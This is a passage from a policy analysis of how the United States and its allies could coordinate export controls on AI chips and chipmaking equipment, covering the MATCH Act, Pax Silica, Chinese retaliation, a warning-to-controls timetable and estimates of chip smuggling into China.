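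They asked company leaders to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, limit who can reach critical systems and rehearse for a breach. They conceded that none of this was new. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) issued its own call to Canadian organisations two days later.

The agencies also urged defenders to use AI, since attackers already did. At the time, a US order was keeping the other four countries from Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released specifically for defence. The statement does not mention the order. Evidently the agencies could still work together while their governments disagreed about access, but only on a statement that required nothing of any of them.

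The second case came on 2 December, when three US bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued its own advisory the same day, citing the American one.

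The NCSC had heard about the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the affected algorithms, but told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and "valid" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The Prime Minister's office also backed the American assessment, according to The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026). ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reports that large American technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, jointly supported their government's advice.

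Six months after the refusal in June, American officials still trusted their British counterparts with a serious secret, and Britain could vouch for an American warning instead of just repeating it. A government with evidence of AI acceleration could likewise show it to allied experts in private, then let them confirm it in public. That would answer the main complaint about the June order, which was that nobody outside the administration could check the reasons for it.

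The request was easy to agree to, however. No government had to refuse a licence, no exporter lost a customer, and both countries already had largely matching timetables for replacing the old encryption. Britain wanted its highest-priority systems moved by the end of 2030. A US order of June 2026 set the same year for the most important federal systems, with an extra year for digital signatures. The NCSC did not change its dates, and Whitehouse only reminded organisations that the deadlines "aren't optional".

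The Five Eyes channel also excludes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose governments Washington or London would need to ask for controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. If either shared its evidence of acceleration only within the Five Eyes, it would be asking those governments to act without showing them that evidence.

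## Getting allies to join: exemptions, shared costs and compulsion

Britain could vouch for the American encryption warning of December 2026 and lose almost nothing, but controls on chips and chipmaking equipment would cost some allies' companies billions a year. A government that wants allies to adopt these controls can reward them for joining, compensate them for their losses, or compel them by applying its own law to their exports.

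Only the United States can do much of this alone. Britain could issue a warning, but it has no advanced AI chips to share out and no export rule that covers machines made in the Netherlands or Japan. It would have to persuade Washington first and then rely on American officials to bargain with everyone else.

### Chips and exemptions as a reward

An exemption is the quickest reward to give, because officials only have to add a country to a list. South Korea won one from the export controls on Russia eight days after the invasion of Ukraine. But an exemption is worth only as much as the burden it removes, so it works as a reward only if the rule hurts countries without one.

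The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the largest attempt to do this with AI chips. BIS sorted countries into three tiers. The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Germany and the Netherlands, whose companies could keep buying advanced chips with few restrictions. The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes, which could buy almost none. The remaining countries, about 120, could buy chips up to a quota.

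The quota was 790 million units of total processing performance per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The American company xAI installed twice that many at a single site in Memphis during 2024. A country could import more than the basic quota because orders below about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards it, approved data-centre companies had separate allowances, and a government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its quota.

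The middle tier included Switzerland, Israel and 17 of the 27 EU members, among them Poland, which hosts thousands of American troops. A company could have filled a data centre in eastern Germany with American chips but faced a quota a few kilometres away in Poland, which is part of the same single market. The European Commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič objected the day the rule came out, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers.

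BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before companies had to comply. It said the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The Trump administration turned to individual deals instead, starting with the Gulf states.

The 2025 rule put Japan and the Netherlands in its top tier, but this was a poor reward because they could already buy all the chips they wanted. Countries in the lower tiers were insulted by their ranking. A ranking might work better if a government could move up by adopting a particular control. The rule did offer a larger quota in return for security commitments, but it lasted only four months, which was too short to show whether many governments would have accepted.

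Allies also have reason to doubt that a reward will last. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, had standing American permission to send equipment to their own factories in China. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this permission, although South Korea had done nothing to deserve the change. It later gave the companies approvals for one year at a time.

Access to the best AI models would be another quick reward, and an easy one for Washington to give. It might also become the most valuable, since an ally that believed the warning would badly want to see the systems behind it. But American officials could withdraw access as fast as they gave it, and after they refused Britain's request in June 2026, few governments would give up a permanent share of an export market in return. Wider access could also defeat the purpose of a warning, if the aim was to limit how many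 laboratories used these models to do AI research.

### Compensation for lost sales

A South Korean or Dutch company loses its Chinese customers under a joint control whether or not its government receives an exemption. In *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, Park (2026), a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that these losses fall unevenly on allied economies and that the United States must acknowledge and offset them if it wants allied cooperation to last. Park notes that Japan's 2023 controls were controversial in Tokyo because some officials and business leaders feared they would provoke Beijing and harm firms with many Chinese customers. Park also thinks the administration's indecision over Nvidia's sales to China has made American policy less credible to allies.

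Company figures support the point about uneven costs. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the equipment bill now before Congress could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales. That is probably near the upper limit, because it roughly equals ASML's total expected sales to China, some of which the bill would not affect. Chips made up about a fifth of South Korea's exports in 2024, and by common estimates Samsung and SK Hynix each make more than a third of their output of one main type of memory in Chinese factories.

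Nvidia would give up much less than ASML under the same package of bills. The bills would bar it from selling Blackwell-generation chips to China for at least 18 months, but it does not sell them there now. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still earned $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips. A Dutch minister could fairly point out that, of the two companies, Congress is asking only ASML to give up existing sales.

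Full compensation would be expensive. ASML keeps a little over half of its sales as gross profit, so losing $9 billion in sales would cost it nearly $5 billion a year in profit before overheads and research. The real loss might be smaller, because chipmakers elsewhere could buy some of the machines.

Governments would also struggle to agree on the size of the loss. ASML's sales to China more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, partly because of stockpiling, so the claim would depend heavily on the baseline year. A company that expected compensation would have a reason to sell China as much as possible first, and the firms that had relied most on China would receive the most public money.

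Besides offering cash, the United States could promise that factories built with American subsidies would buy allied machines, lower its tariffs on an ally's goods, or pay for joint research. Tariff cuts might take only weeks, but new spending would have to go through Congress. Compensation is the slowest and most expensive way to win allies over, but it probably lasts longest. A Dutch government would find controls much easier to defend at home if ASML already had signed orders to replace its lost sales.

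### Chinese retaliation

An ally that joins export controls risks Chinese retaliation as well as lost sales. Beijing can choose whom to punish, and an ally that relies on Chinese materials may suffer more than the country that asked for the controls. When South Korea agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system, China stopped group tours to South Korea but did not punish American retailers. It also closed most of the stores in China owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land for the system.

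Critical minerals give China a more powerful weapon. It refines about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which go into magnets for cars, weapons and factory machines, and it produces nearly all primary gallium, which chipmakers use. China has put limits on these exports several times:

| Date | Chinese measure | What it followed | Who felt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium | Allied chip-equipment controls | Buyers everywhere |
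| December 2024 | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | New US chip controls, one day earlier | American buyers |
| April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | US tariffs | Buyers everywhere, including European and Japanese carmakers |
| October 2025 | Wider rare-earth controls, some on goods made abroad | New US export restrictions | Suspended before most took effect |

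In spring 2025 Suzuki stopped making one of its cars in Japan, and several European parts suppliers closed production lines, because of a tariff dispute the United States had started. China's October measures resembled the American foreign direct product rule, since they required Chinese permission for some foreign goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value. China suspended them for a year after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month. In turn, the United States suspended for a year a rule that had extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by a listed firm. Retaliation had therefore won relief from an American export control within weeks, and an ally that had copied the rule would have been left enforcing it alone.

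The Netherlands experienced some of this in the same month. At the end of September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. It cited mismanagement, but court papers showed that American officials had earlier told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to win an exemption from the new ownership rule. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and within weeks carmakers around the world were short of its cheap, ordinary chips (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*).

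European governments worried about these risks well before the latest dispute. The Business Times' *Europe tries to take on China without launching a new trade war* (2026) describes their concern about Beijing's hold on critical minerals and chips, alongside a trade deficit with China of more than €1 billion a day. Japan is somewhat better placed. After China interrupted its rare-earth supplies in 2010, Japan paid for mines and stockpiles elsewhere, and over more than a decade it reduced China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90 percent to roughly 60 percent.

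Sharing the risk of Chinese retaliation would cost allies less than replacing ASML's profits. The world produces less than a thousand tonnes of gallium a year, so a common stock large enough for several months would fit in one warehouse. A promise to share it with any member that China singled out would matter most to the governments that most fear retaliation. The allies would have to buy the gallium before the warning, because afterwards they would be trying to buy it from China while restricting exports to China.

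### What the MATCH Act would compel

Compulsion means telling an ally that if it doesn't adopt an export control, Washington will impose one for it. The MATCH Act would set a schedule for doing this with chipmaking equipment. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican congressman, introduced the bill on 2 April 2026 with supporters from both parties. The account below is based on the bill as introduced (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026).

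Within 60 days of the bill becoming law, the Commerce and State departments would list the equipment and the Chinese factories it covers. They would immediately start asking allied supplier countries, mainly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt two controls. The first would keep covered equipment out of China, except at factories that foreign companies already own there. The second would keep nearly all chip-industry goods out of the listed factories and ban anyone from servicing the machines inside.

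On day 150 the departments would have to certify to Congress that every allied supplier had put both controls into force, or name those that had not. Commerce would then have to extend American law to equipment from the countries named. It could do so directly, through the foreign direct product rule, or indirectly, by forbidding the use of American components in machines for China. ASML would find the second method hard to avoid, because its subsidiary in San Diego supplies the light sources in its machines.

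The departments could postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days. They would have to show that an ally was taking "concrete, verifiable steps" and that they had acted to prevent stockpiling in the meantime. An ally that complied late could still get the American controls lifted. If that ally later weakened its own controls, Commerce would have 60 days to restore the American ones. The act would expire after five years.

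The equipment test covers any machine or component that China cannot yet make in large volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. The bill names some of these, including every immersion lithography machine "regardless of overlay", the measurement the Dutch had used to exempt ASML's older models from controls. The bill also subjects a foreign machine to American law if it contains any controlled American content or a chip made with American tools, which in practice covers every modern machine.

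The list of factories is just as broad, covering every Chinese company that makes chip equipment and any plant that SMIC, Huawei or Hua Hong has ever owned, even one that makes older types of chip for cars or washing machines. Servicing includes repairs, software updates, training and advice by phone. These rules would close the gap that let Dutch and Japanese engineers keep working in advanced Chinese factories, but they could also hurt the allies. Gore-Langton compares a halt in maintenance with the Nexperia shortage, since many of the world's ordinary chips are made on ASML machines in China.

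Other versions of the bill are somewhat gentler. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) describes a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" as the best and most sustainable path. In April, Baumgartner offered a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gives allies more time.

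| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licence applications | Officials refuse them | Officials refuse them | Officials refuse them unless the exporter makes a case |
| Servicing at listed factories | Banned in effect | Banned in effect | Allowed with a licence |
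| What triggers American rules | Ally has not matched both controls | The same, and diplomacy has failed and delay would harm US security | Ally has not matched both controls |

Japan and the Netherlands would both have missed the 150-day deadline but met the 240-day one, counting from their 2023 understanding with Washington. Counting from the American rule of October 2022, they would have missed both. But the Dutch trade minister can add machines to the national list in a day, so 150 days is enough for a government that wants to comply.

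The MATCH Act would give Commerce little new power. BIS wrote a similar rule for foreign equipment in December 2024 and chose to exempt the Netherlands and Japan. The bill would take away that choice. American negotiators could then truthfully tell the Dutch government that they could not grant a delay. This would strengthen their threat, but it would also leave them less able to trade a delay for something else they needed, such as help with a warning.

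### The sponsors and the Europeans

*H.R. 8170/S. 4281, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH)* (2026), an endorsement by the Washington lobbying group FDD Action, says the bill "closes the allied gap". The bill's stated aim, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, is to stop foreign suppliers from backfilling. The sponsors can point to the Dutch controls of 2023 as evidence that pressure works.

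The Dutch government has resisted harder this time. Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the bill went "way too far". He first wanted to get it out of the annual defence bill, to which congressional leaders wanted to attach it. Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*, quotes what he plans to do if Congress passes the chip bill: "our message to the US administration will be to not enforce it". On 27 November, ten Dutch lawmakers proposed that the government ask the European Commission to reject the bill's reach into other countries, according to Xinhua's *The Netherlands strongly opposes U.S. semiconductor export control bill* (2026).

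On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Several ministers raised the bill with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, who joined by video. Germany has ASML suppliers to protect, and one of them, Zeiss, warned of a disproportionate burden on European firms. The French trade minister, Nicolas Forissier, said, "Of course we are worried." Šefčovič, now the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cites Politico. The Commission also said it shares the American aim, according to *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) from the German news agency dpa-AFX.

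Šefčovič added that European controls are effective and that there is "no leakage". This doesn't answer the sponsors' main complaint, which is about sales that European law allows. The objection to the method is stronger, because an ally that writes its own control also supplies the customs officers, licensing staff and prosecutors to enforce it, and may supply none of them if the control is forced on it.

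The United States tried to compel European governments in June 1982, when President Reagan extended American controls to European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and Reagan lifted the controls in November. Compulsion worked better after the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018. The EU forbade its companies to comply, but most large ones left Iran because they feared losing the American market. ASML has American customers, shareholders and suppliers, so it would probably obey American controls too, even if the Dutch government told it not to.

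Compulsion would therefore be quick if Commerce used its existing powers, and it would probably stop most of the sales. Its drawbacks are mainly political. If the US government had a warning to share in December 2026, it would have to ask for Dutch help while Dutch ministers were lobbying Congress to keep American law out of their export decisions.

The bill had come close to passing by then. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Chow reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) that by July members of Congress were trying to add it to the defence bill along with two measures on AI chips, a plan that Beijing condemned. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed,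 and he gave it on 3 December. Faisal reports that the negotiated version keeps the 150 days but lets companies service restricted machines in China with American permission.

Five days later the outcome was less certain. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, called the bill too broad and said it might have to wait until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support for tighter controls. Sjoerdsma planned to make the Dutch case in Washington on 9 and 10 December. If the bill became law on the last day of 2026, the allies' deadline would be 30 May 2027.

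Even then it would do little about an acceleration already under way, because equipment controls work slowly and the act doesn't cover cloud access or training runs. It would help most by settling the equipment question before a warning came, so that the allies could spend the first weeks after it on something else.

### Pax Silica and the first week

The allies could start in an existing forum, Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025 to coordinate supply chains for chips, AI, energy and critical minerals. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed its declaration at the start, and by August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to the think tank ITIF (2026). The Netherlands joined in June 2026, on the same day as the European Commission. Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands during a trip mainly to argue against the MATCH Act. His government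 hoped that appearing to be a reliable partner would help persuade Congress that the existing Dutch controls were enough.

Pax Silica is non-binding. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean lists the usual criticisms, that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada, but still considers it the best-placed group of its kind. Its members include Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so the governments that matter most for chips and chipmaking equipment already meet there, unlike in the Five Eyes.

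On 15 November 2026 the United States, India and eight other members went further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that they agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as a shared endeavour. The declaration provides for five working groups on protecting strategic technologies and infrastructure but imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The ten signatories make up well under half of the forum's membership.

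The group's funding is modest and partly unsettled. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) questions how members will finance and monitor a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama. The fund would replace about three weeks of the gross profit that ASML could lose under the MATCH Act. American officials also plan a system to check shipments and speed trusted ones through customs, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). If it works, customs officers could use the same data to look for diverted chips.

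Pax Silica cannot stop shipments itself because it has no power to issue or refuse licences, and its members could not agree a list of controlled goods in the first week after a warning unless someone had already drafted it. In that week, its officials could still name one person in each government to receive evidence, ask members to report unusually large orders of chips and machines, and ask each government to hold doubtful shipments under its existing powers. The five working groups would be well suited to this if their members had already met and had secure ways to communicate.

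The government with the evidence would do better to show it first to the few countries that can block a measure, and tell the rest of the forum once those countries had agreed to stop shipments. If two dozen governments learned at once that new controls were coming, Chinese buyers would probably hear within days and order whatever they could.

The forum could be more useful to the wider membership on minerals, which have been part of its work from the start. Members could agree now on how to share gallium and rare earths if China cut off supplies to one of them, then announce the agreement on the day the controls began. That would give a government such as South Korea's, which saw China retaliate against Lotte, one less reason to wait and see what the others do.

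## A timetable from warning to working controls, and how to tell it is failing

Suppose the US government decides in January 2027 that AI systems are speeding up AI research. On Monday 1 February it shows its evidence to Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan. The table shows which measures these governments could have in force after 72 hours, two weeks, three months and a year. The response is fastest when the warning comes from the US, because most of the early measures are American.

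"Precedent" in the last column means that a government has taken the same legal step at about that speed, not that it would agree to do so again.

| In force by | Measure | Who acts | Legal step | Decision it waits on | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | End outside access to the most capable models | United States | Letter to each developer | Whether to accept that American customers may lose access too | Precedent (June 2026) |
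| 4 February | Stop new AI chips for Chinese buyers | United States | Letters to sellers, then an interim final rule | Whether to give up the remaining legal sales | Precedent, if the text already exists |
| 4 February | Halt large training runs and automated AI research | United States | No clear power; a request to companies | Whether the companies will stop together | Assumption |
| 15 February | Confirm the evidence in public | Britain | None | Whether its experts are convinced | Precedent (December 2026) |
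| 15 February | Cut off smaller Chinese tenants in data centres abroad | United States, host countries | Lower threshold in the November 2026 cloud rule | Whether hosts will admit inspectors | Precedent for the rule; assumption for inspections |
| 15 February | Stop high-bandwidth memory for China | South Korea | Public notice | What Washington offers in return | Assumption |
| 15 February | Block more Chinese chip buyers by name | Taiwan | Additions to its entity list | Which companies, on what evidence | Precedent for the step (June 2025) |
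| 15 February | Block single shipments of lithography parts | Germany | Order by the economy ministry | Whether two other ministries agree | Assumption |
| 2 May | Control the remaining immersion lithography machines | Netherlands | Ministerial regulation | Whether the cabinet accepts ASML's losses | Precedent for the step; assumption for the decision |
| 2 May | Tighten licences for machines already on the Japanese list | Japan | Withdrawal of bulk licences | Whether to risk Chinese retaliation | Precedent for the step (2019) |
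| 2 May | Make developers report how they use their compute | United States | New rule, perhaps a new law | Whether Congress will act | Assumption |
| 1 February 2028 | Add new types of machine and restrict servicing | Japan, Netherlands | Amended lists and new rules on services | Agreement on a technical text | Precedent for the lists (2023); assumption for services |
| 1 February 2028 | Inspected limits on training | United States, host countries, perhaps China | New laws and an agreement | Whether China takes part | Assumption |

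In the first 72 hours, nearly everything depends on the US government. Its first two measures would keep models and chips from outsiders. Only the third would slow the acceleration, but it has the weakest legal basis, so officials would probably have to start by asking the companies to stop. Three days is an optimistic guess for getting them to agree, since OpenAI and Google did not join Anthropic's much milder delay of November 2026.

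The cloud rule of November 2026 is the best precedent for a three-day rule, although it had been in draft for weeks or months. McGuire (2026) reports in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, a Council on Foreign Relations article, that the rule also restored limits on Chinese shell companies that order AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. These limits are part of what Washington would want from Taiwan and South Korea, so it could ask both to match them.

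Japan appears twice because its trade ministry, METI, can tighten licences for listed items within days but needed about four months to add new ones in 2023. At that pace, if Japan decided on 15 February to control more machines, the rule would take effect around 9 June.

The May dates assume that the Dutch and Japanese governments decide within three months. If the talks went at the pace of those in 2022 and 2023, the governments would reach an understanding on 24 May, and the controls would start on 17 November in Japan and 27 December in the Netherlands.

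### The arithmetic of delay

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to an October 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series by a research institute that tracks AI trends. If the world's total stock of AI computing power grows at the same rate, a delay of *d* days multiplies it by

2^(d ÷ 274)

where 274 is the number of days in nine months. For a delay of 112 days the exponent is 0.41 and the result 1.33, so the world would have a third more AI computing power by the time the measure started.

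The assumption about the total stock looks sound. Epoch AI found separately that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales. Over the same period, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, because newer chips are especially good at that work. The table gives both rates, since the agent rate is more relevant if agents are doing the research.

| Delay | What took that long | Total computing power grows by a factor of | Capacity to run agents grows by a factor of |
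|---|---|---|---|
| 18 days | The American order on two Anthropic models | 1.05 | 1.08 |
| 112 days | Reaching the Dutch and Japanese understanding | 1.33 | 1.60 |
| 150 days | The MATCH bill's deadline for allies | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| 329 days | Bringing the Dutch controls into force | 2.3 | 4.0 |

The last column extends a single year's growth, which may not continue. Sales growth has slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If doubling took a full year, the total would grow by a factor of 1.9 during a delay of 329 days.

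These figures cover the whole world. They suit measures of restraint best, because 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *AI chips*. China has about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself, and its stock may grow at a different rate.

A new chip ban affects only what a country would otherwise have imported legally. Suppose, for illustration, that China has 100 units of computing power and adds five a month, two of them through legal imports. Waiting 112 days to impose the ban would let in about seven more units, or 7 percent of the starting total. If buyers tripled their legal orders during the wait, about 22 units would get in. If the aim is to deny China computing power, the rush to buy can matter more than the delay.

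The legal share has probably shrunk. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China after official Nvidia exports paused, at least by the chips' rated speed. But one permitted chip can still add a lot of computing power. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the export controls, and China bought almost $18 billion worth before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Those chips equalled about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), or roughly a ninth of China's total AI computing power at the end of 2025.

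### Preparing before a warning

By the same formula, the world's computing power grew by a factor of 1.33 during the 112 days of Dutch talks, and by a factor of 1.73 during the 217 days of drafting, announcements and notice that followed. Preparation might shorten the talks a little, but it could remove most of the 217 days.

Each government could write its rule in advance, with the technical annex and the legal justification, and leave only the date blank. This would be hard for Japan, because METI normally publishes a draft for comment, and Chinese buyers can learn from the draft what to order. Japanese government lawyers would need to work out beforehand when METI may shorten the comment period.

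Draft rules need agreed thresholds, such as the processing performance at which a chip is controlled or the overlay error at which a lithography machine is. Allies could settle these in quiet technical meetings without any minister having to commit to using them. They would have to revise the thresholds about once a year because, as chips get faster, a fixed threshold for rented computing power would cover customers who rent fewer and fewer chips.

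Naming a contact in each licensing office would cost even less. That official and a deputy would need security clearance and a secure line, or the evidence would be held at an embassy until someone cleared to read it was found. *To Win the AI Race, Bolster Export Control Enforcement With Intelligence* (Chung, 2025) argues for a standing intelligence channel on AI with the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, so that coordination depends less on one-off cases. Chung, a former US intelligence officer, thinks some governments would share more about smuggling through such a channel than they could in public. Chung also proposes placing about ten intelligence specialists in the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which would require only agreements between agencies.

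Allies might hesitate to use the channel. In *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race*, Chung acknowledges their concern that Washington could use what they share for other ends, such as a trade deal with Beijing. Their concern is reasonable because Washington suspended one of its own controls in such a deal in 2025.

Temporary measures would help most with equipment. A 90-day hold on chipmaking machines would stop Chinese factories from repeating their 2023 stockpiling while the allies negotiated, though it would not affect AI systems within those 90 days. A minister could also defend a hold with an end date more easily than a permanent ban, since ASML would lose little if the government let the orders go through in May. Germany's six-month orders against individual deals already work this way.

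### The danger of a rule in the drawer

A government that has a rule ready may use it on thin evidence. While a rule is being drafted, officials from other departments ask difficult questions, companies explain what it would disrupt, and a false alarm may be discovered. Once the text is finished, a nervous minister only has to sign it. In June 2026, for example, Commerce needed only a letter to issue its order on Anthropic's models, and sent it within three days of the models' release.

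But nobody had prepared that order in the sense meant here. Commerce used its existing power in the form it could draft fastest, and shut out far more people than its stated concern required. An unprepared government in a hurry would probably do the same after a warning, so failing to draft an order in advance would make the measure cruder without making it much less likely.

Preparation also lets allies decide calmly what should trigger a measure. They could require technical experts from a second government to review and confirm the evidence, as Britain's cyber security agency did with the encryption discovery in December 2026. They could also make each measure expire after 90 days unless ministers renew it based on new evidence.

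This answers the objection fairly well for short holds on chips or cloud access. It is less convincing for controls that governments want for other reasons. Many members of Congress would like a broader equipment ban whether or not AI is accelerating, so they would have a strong incentive to treat a weak warning as a strong one. An end date is a poor safeguard if the same majority can keep renewing the ban. Allies could therefore leave new equipment bans out of the emergency package and prepare only the temporary hold.

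### What failure would look like in the data

| Sign of failure | Data that would show it | When it would show | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockpiling | Monthly customs figures; China's share of toolmakers' sales; new orders | One to three months | Late delivery of old orders |
| Backfilling | Chinese imports of the restricted item, by country of origin; new products from rival firms | Months for existing products, years for new ones | Demand rising everywhere |
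| Diverging licence decisions | Applications, approvals and refusals for each item in each country | Weeks, if governments share the figures | Different kinds of buyers |
| Smuggling | Chips shipped to a data centre compared with chips found there; grey-market prices | Weeks for prices, a year or more for court cases | Chips in transit or storage |

Allies should agree in advance on the level that sets off an alarm, because every government can find an innocent explanation for its own exporters' sales. China's share of ASML's sales of new machines tripled in the second quarter of 2023. Almost any alarm level would have caught the rise when ASML published its results in July, several weeks before the Dutch controls started. ASML's old backlog explains part of the rise, but a short hold would have been justified while officials checked.

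Because other suppliers can backfill lost sales, China's total purchases, including those from Chinese toolmakers, matter more than any one country's exports. If American sales of an etching machine to China fall by 50 units and Japanese sales rise by 45, the control has mostly moved business from one ally to another, and the United States needs to discuss this with Japan. If Chinese factories instead buy those 45 machines from a Chinese toolmaker, the control has lost most of its effect even though no ally has broken its commitments, and the allies need to reconsider whether to keep it.

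Governments rarely publish their licence decisions, so allies would have to exchange them privately. They could compare decisions on chipmaking equipment one by one, because there are few applications. Dutch officials expected about 20 a year under their 2023 rule. Before a warning, allies could also test whether they make the same decisions by giving each licensing office the same ten invented applications. If Tokyo approved six and Washington none, they would know that their policies differed even though their control lists matched.

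Grey-market prices are the fastest indicator of smuggling. Epoch AI reports that smuggled servers in China could sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. A rising premium suggests that a ban is restricting supply, but a falling one is ambiguous, since smugglers may be bringing in more chips or buyers may have turned to Huawei.

### How many chips get through

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He said Nvidia had complied with the controls. Senators also asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, but McGuire found the answers evasive.

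The most detailed public estimate of AI chip smuggling into China is Epoch AI's, from April 2026. Its researchers added up the cases in indictments and press investigations and reached nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. They then adjusted for false or exaggerated allegations and for undetected smuggling. As a check, they made a second estimate by multiplying the number of grey-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle. The combined estimate was 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's AI computing power, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

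That range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI allows for a share from 10 to 80 percent. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, had earlier used a model of known cases to estimate that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Epoch AI's central figure for that year is similar, but this is weak confirmation because it took part of its method from the earlier study. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that the flow roughly tripled in 2025.

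Two alleged schemes account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in Epoch AI's list of diversion cases. US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed many of them on to China. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. No court has ruled on either allegation, and the roughly 50,000 missing processors may not all be in China.

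CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four stages: buying the chips, evading customs controls, leaving port and shipping onwards through another country. The Megaspeed case suggests that officials should concentrate on the first stage. In late 2023, three weeks after US rules began to cover the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a newly registered Singapore firm. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire, citing the *New York Times*, says the company ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and then bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Its accounts would have given anyone who checked them reason to question the purchases, which would have looked to a customs officer like ordinary shipments to Singapore.

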